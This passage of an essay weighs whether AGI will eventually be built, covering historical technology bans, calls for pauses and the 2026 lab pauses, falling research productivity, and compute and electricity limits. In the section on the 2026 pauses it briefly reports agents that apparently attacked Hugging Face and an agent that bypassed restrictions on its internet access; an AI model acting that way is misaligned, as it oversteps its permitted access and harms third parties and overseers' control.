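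In these cases, it is hard to tell whether a technology has been abandoned or only delayed. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the periods of restraint for geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials as running "to present", and no one can say whether the restraint will last. Fifty years is a long time, but more than four centuries passed between Leonardo da Vinci's design for a flying screw and a working helicopter, so a technology that has been held back for decades may still be built.

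Sandberg's survey of past technology bans suggests that they tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, few people want the technology, and one authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. He found no ban that was completely effective.

AGI currently has only the first of these advantages. Frontier models need enormous data centres, and Carlsmith notes that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so even that control may not be enough. The incentives to build AGI are also stronger than they were for geoengineering or nuclear power, because a company can charge for the work its AGI does, while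 most of the benefit of a cooler climate or cleaner air goes to people who didn't pay for it.

A permanent ban would also have to hold in every future year. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of failing in any year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. It would have a good chance of holding permanently only if the yearly risk kept falling quickly. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the risk would rise, since progress in other fields would let smaller groups do the work with less equipment.

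But a ban might slow that progress. At first, the cost of nuclear plants fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. AI Impacts explains that after about 1970, regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the high cost discouraged further construction. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists. A ban on AGI would therefore be most likely to succeed before anyone knew how to build it.

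Grace warns against dismissing a delay just because it can't last for ever. She is right about policy, since thirty extra years could matter a great deal to the people who live through them. But even a delay of three hundred years is consistent with the claim that AGI will eventually be built.

### Calls to stop, and the pauses of 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The proposed ban covers machines that far outperform all humans, so it might permit a system that only just qualified as AGI, though the first AGI would probably be superhuman at many things.

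Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment.

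By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It then paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

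Developers can evidently stop while their rivals continue, which one would not expect from Vinge's argument. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI said it would end its September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The November release shows that the company had not given up on more capable models, though it doesn't show when training resumed.

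Competition also limits how long such a pause can last. A developer who is ahead can slow down to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. In February 2026, Semafor reported that under Anthropic's new policy, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A longer pause would probably need government support, which the American government has refused to give. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Their agreement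 doesn't require either country to slow development, though it might one day help them negotiate a slowdown.

None of this comes close to a permanent stop. The president's refusal isn't permanent either, since his successor could reverse it, and a serious accident could change opinion faster than an election. The view that people will choose never to build AGI therefore relies on a decision that no major government has yet made, and that every later government would have to keep.

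### Whether research could become too expensive

Research could also dwindle without a ban if progress came to cost more than it was worth. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies put far more money and people into the work.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this finding to argue that self-improving AI will not quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent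 this slowdown, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

Falling research productivity is a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against AGI. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also allows that falling productivity may pose little threat to research that needs to go only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond existing knowledge. It is unclear whether AGI is that close.

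Even if AGI is a long way off, the fishing comparison implies that it would be delayed rather than prevented. Bloom's figures for the whole economy limit future progress to about 19 years' worth at today's rate only if research productivity keeps halving every 13 years. In the fishing comparison, productivity falls as discoveries are made, not as time passes, so when discoveries slow down, the decline in productivity slows too.

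Suppose instead that productivity halves after every 13 years' worth of *progress*. After *t* years of constant effort, researchers will have made

13 × log₂(1 + *t*/18.8)

years' worth of progress at today's rate. This grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. If AGI needed 50 years' worth, it would take about 250 years, and if it needed 100 years' worth, about 3,900. A ceiling appears if effort itself keeps shrinking. If effort halved every 20 years, for example, total progress would never exceed about 17 years' worth. So if ideas only ever get harder to find, and never run out, steady effort is enough for the eventuality claim, although the wait could be longer than recorded history.

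Computing power has nearer limits. Thorstad cites a finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If AGI is like these problems, each further gain of the same size will multiply the cost. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. At that rate of growth, their spending would equal the present output of the world economy in about nine years.

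Electricity imposes a similar limit. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's September 2026 list, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled every year, it would also take about nine years to reach the current electricity use of the whole United States. Better chips will help less than they used to, because the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

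These limits on growth cast doubt on forecasts that depend on ever larger training runs, but they don't force anyone to stop pursuing AGI. Developers whose budgets had levelled off could still look for better algorithms, and the brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't have to consume a power station's output. High costs could end the effort only if investors and governments lost interest and never regained it. Funders did lose interest in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and the late 1980s, but the money returned both times.
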